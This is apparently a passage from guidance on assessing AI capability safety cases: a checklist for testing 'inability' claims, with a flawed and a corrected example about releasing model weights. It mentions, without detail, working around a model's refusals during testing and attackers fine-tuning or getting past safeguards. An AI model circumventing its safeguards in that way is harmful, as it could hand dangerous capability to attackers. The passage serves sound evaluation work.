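1. Do all the scores in the inability argument belong to the model that the developer plans to release?
2. Did the developer fix the threshold before seeing the results?
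3. Did the untuned model have good prompts, suitable tools and enough attempts, and did the testers deal with refusals?
4. Did anyone fine-tune this model on data from the dangerous field, using more than one method?
5. Which attackers could match that budget and data, and which could exceed them?
6. Was the score still rising at the largest budget? If so, how much more compute would take it over the threshold?
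7. If the author relies on a stronger model elsewhere, can attackers get it, get past its safeguards and fine-tune it? Is it strong in the same field?
8. When does the claim expire, and what would trigger an earlier retest?

The following paragraph fails most of these checks:

> General models now outperform specialists. GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT without training in finance, which shows that fine-tuning adds little to a modern model. Our model scores 55, far below the danger threshold of 70, and a competitor's model already scores 85. Releasing the weights is therefore safe.

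With the figures from the worked example, a correct version would be:

> Our model scored 55 on the hacking test after we searched for the best prompts and tools and worked around its refusals. The danger threshold is 70. In December 2026 we fine-tuned the model on security data, using worked examples and reinforcement learning. The best version cost €100,000 in compute and scored 63. Scores were still rising by about 3 points for each doubling of compute, and on that trend the model would reach 70 at about €500,000. We therefore claim inability only for attackers who can spend no more than €200,000 and have no better data than ours. We will retest by December 2027, or sooner if better data or methods appear. These results do not justify releasing the weights, because better-funded attackers could then fine-tune the model too. To justify release, we would have to show that those attackers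 can already do as much with a model they can download, and we have not yet tested that.
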